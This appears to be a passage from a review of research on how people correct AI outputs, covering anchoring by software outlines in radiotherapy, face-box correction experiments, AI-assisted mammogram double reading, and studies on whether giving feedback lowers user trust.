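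Radiologists might follow fewer of the AI's mistakes if disagreeing with it were easier. Pesapane recommends that they write one line whenever they overrule the AI or change their own reading to match it. After a year, the notes would show where the system tends to fail in that department. He offers this as advice, not as an experimental result. A hospital could test whether easier disagreement helps by giving a "disagree" button to some radiologists, chosen at random, and comparing how often they and their colleagues act on false marks.

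In annotation, training only on painted regions, as RootPainter3D does, limits the damage from errors that people leave.

### Anchoring and outlines for radiotherapy

Anchoring is the tendency to stay too close to the first value one sees. Daee and colleagues found that the starting positions of sliders anchored people's numerical answers. Pesapane's study uses the word for cases in which a radiologist gives up a correct first reading after seeing the AI's recommendation, although in the usual sense the radiologist's own reading would have been the anchor.

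An outline on a scan can be an anchor too. Before radiotherapy, doctors outline the tumour and the organs they want to protect, and software can draw a first version for them to edit. If a doctor would have put the edge of an organ in one place and the software puts it in another, a simple model of the result is

edited edge = doctor's own edge + w × (software's edge − doctor's own edge)

where w is the strength of the pull. At w = 0 the doctor ignores the software's outline, and at w = 1 the doctor accepts it as it is.

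The same pull makes doctors agree more with one another, even if the software is wrong. Suppose the true edge of a heart is at 50 mm on some scale. One doctor would draw it at 48 mm and another at 52 mm. The software puts it at 42 mm, and w is 0.5 for both doctors:

| | First doctor | Second doctor | Distance between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drawn by hand | 48 mm | 52 mm | 4 mm |
| Edited from the software's outline | 45 mm | 47 mm | 2 mm |

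The doctors' outlines are now half as far apart, but both are further from the true edge. In the formula, the distance between the outlines is multiplied by 1 − w wherever the software puts the edge, so closer agreement between clinicians is weak evidence that their outlines have become more accurate.

RootPainter3D gives some idea of how much a model's outline influences the person correcting it. A physician corrected the model's heart outlines for calculating radiation doses. The corrections raised the average Dice score against hand-drawn outlines only from 0.945 to 0.952, which closed about 13% of the gap to a perfect match. Leaving most of the model's outline in place is also part of the reason the physician eventually worked much faster than by hand.

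This could be anchoring, or the physician may have sensibly left edges that were already acceptable. Having the physician outline the same cases by hand twice would help distinguish these explanations. If the two outlines also scored about 0.95 against each other, most of the remaining gap would be ordinary variation. With only one physician, the study also can't show whether the software would make different doctors' outlines more similar.

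A hospital could directly measure how strongly the software's outline pulls on doctors' edits by changing the outline's size. Half of the doctors would start with an outline 3 mm too large and the other half with one 3 mm too small. If their edited outlines end up 2 mm apart on average, then w, the strength of the pull, is 2/6, or about a third. The test would have to use scans that aren't used for treatment.

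For numbers, Daee and colleagues improved the predictions by dividing out the model's own estimate. An outline has no single number to divide out, but software given w could estimate how far each doctor had wanted to move the edge.

### Moving the right boxes

People often have to correct a model on exactly the images where the right answer is hard to see. Pesenti and colleagues created this difficulty in their study of face boxes by heavily blurring the photographs. Participants had six seconds to confirm the model's box or drag it to a better position, and they could not resize it.

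In their first experiment, 359 people each judged 40 images. The model's box fitted the face perfectly on 24 of them. On eight it covered a quarter of the face area, and on the other eight it missed completely. The average overlap with the correct box changed as follows:

| Model's box | Before human correction | After human correction |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 100% | 80% |
| Wrong | 12.5% | 69% |
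| All images | 65% | 76% |

People greatly improved the incorrect boxes, though on average they still missed about a third of the correct area. They also made the correct boxes worse, reducing the overlap to 92% on easy images and 67% on difficult ones.

People gained 56.5 points on each wrong box and lost 20 on each right one. Calculated as in the opening example, the break-even point is 56.5 / 76.5, or about 74%. If the averages stayed the same, these people's corrections would have worsened the results of a model that placed more than 74% of its boxes correctly. With clear photographs and no time limit, they would probably do much better, and the break-even point would be higher.

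Pesenti and colleagues were mainly interested in order effects, in which the sequence of examples influences people's judgments. In an earlier study by Mahsan Nourani and others (2021), people who saw an AI succeed early relied on it too much, while people who saw it fail early underestimated it. Participants could not correct the AI, so it was unclear whether the same would happen in an interface that allowed corrections.

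The researchers therefore varied when the model's mistakes appeared. For one group, the share of correct boxes rose from 40% in the first half of the session to 80% in the second. For another it fell from 80% to 40%, and for a third it stayed at 60%. People who saw most of the mistakes early were slightly less likely to follow the model's wrong boxes on difficult images. Their final boxes overlapped with the wrong ones by 19%, compared with 24% in the other two groups. They rated the model's accuracy and trustworthiness at 3.06 out of 7, almost the same as the other groups' 3.11 and 3.13.

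In a second experiment, 354 people completed two sessions and believed that the model had learned from users' feedback in between. The quality of the first session had no significant effect on how much people agreed with the model in the second. Pesenti and colleagues suggest that people may reset their expectations when they hear that a model has changed. That would be useful in a system that retrains often, but the experiment had no comparison group that heard nothing about an update.

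Reordering the images would therefore do little to prevent wrong corrections. Image difficulty mattered far more. In the first experiment, the average overlap was 88% on easy images and 62% on difficult ones. Sharper images, more time or an "I can't tell" button seem more promising, although the researchers didn't test them. When people make wrong corrections because they misread an explanation, practice can help, as it did for users of Explanation Navigator.

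Having someone else check the output has also had some success. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (2026), a second reader reviewed an AI's or a person's first opinion on each mammogram. When the first opinion was wrong, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high if that opinion had come from the AI. Readers were apparently more willing to overrule a machine than a colleague. But they dismissed a few cancers that the AI had correctly flagged, and final accuracy was lower with the AI (80.8%) than with a human first reader (85.0%) because the AI raised more false alarms.

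Another way to protect correct outputs is to show people fewer of them. Suppose the software for the model that is 95% accurate sends the reviewer only the 100 least certain of 1,000 outputs, including 30 of the 50 errors. The reviewer fixes 18 errors and spoils 3.5 of the 70 correct outputs, which raises accuracy to 96.45%. Reviewing all 1,000 would have lowered it to 93.25%. However, nobody checks the other 20 errors, where the model was more confident, and those may be the ones a person could help with most.

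### Does correcting a model make people distrust it?

Correcting a model's mistakes may give people a poor opinion of it, even when the model is fairly good. Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2020), in *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust*, tested this with 153 people and a simulated system for finding faces in photographs. Everyone reviewed 90 images in three rounds of 30, and 18 of the 90 contained mistakes. One group only reported whether each result was right. The other also deleted wrong boxes and drew missing ones around faces, and believed that the system was learning from this between rounds.

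The people who corrected boxes gave lower estimates of the system's accuracy and trusted it less. Both differences were significant but small, accounting for about 3.5% of the variation in accuracy estimates and 4.9% of the variation in trust. The differences appeared whether the system's accuracy rose from 70% to 90%, stayed at 80% or fell from 90% to 70%.

Honeycutt and colleagues suspect that correcting a mistake makes it easier to remember, since people spend more time on it than on a right answer. But only one of the groups expected the system to learn, and people in that group might have been disappointed that it didn't learn more.

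The same researchers separated these explanations in *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust*, which they released in July 2026. Its first experiment used the same faces and fixed the system's accuracy at 80%. Some people redrew boxes and others only judged the results, and within each group some believed that the system was learning and others did not. The analysis covered 107 people:

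| Measure | Effect of redrawing boxes | Effect of believing the system was learning |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated accuracy | Lower, but not significant (p = 0.050) | Not significant |
| How the system had changed | Significantly more negative | Not significant |
| Trust | Not significant | Not significant |

People who redrew boxes thought the system had got worse, although it hadn't changed. That result was only just significant, and the result for estimated accuracy only just missed significance, so neither is conclusive. In the abstract, Honeycutt and colleagues write that giving feedback lowered both trust and perceived accuracy, which matches their 2020 study but is a stronger claim than this experiment supports.

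The experiment is also only partly independent of the 2020 study, because two of its four groups consist of people from that study. The researchers collected new data only for the other two. The new data still make disappointment a less likely explanation, since what people believed about learning made no significant difference.

The other two experiments used text. A simple classifier labelled passages from textbooks as history or computer science and highlighted the five words that had contributed most to its answer. One group gave no feedback they expected the system to use. A second group corrected the labels and rated the highlighted words, and a third did the same but also chose better words. The classifier was right 80% of the time throughout and did not learn from any group's feedback.

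Among 144 online workers, the type of feedback had no significant effect on estimated accuracy or trust. All three groups thought the classifier had become more accurate, whereas people in the face experiment thought that system had become less accurate. To test whether the order of the passages had caused this, the researchers varied it in a third experiment with 94 people from a university computing department, but the results were much the same.

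Honeycutt and colleagues' explanation is that a face is either in a box or not, so correcting the box feels like cleaning up after the system. But choosing the five most relevant words is partly a matter of opinion, so changing them may feel more like teaching the system your own judgment. If that is right, asking users for preferences would damage trust less than asking them to fix obvious mistakes.

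But the text task also had half as many items per round as the face task, and it showed an explanation with every answer, which might have made mistakes look more reasonable. The researchers acknowledge that they did not vary subjectivity directly. A better test would give everyone the same photographs and boxes to adjust. Half would fit each box to a face, which has one right answer, and half would use it to crop the photograph into the portrait they liked best.
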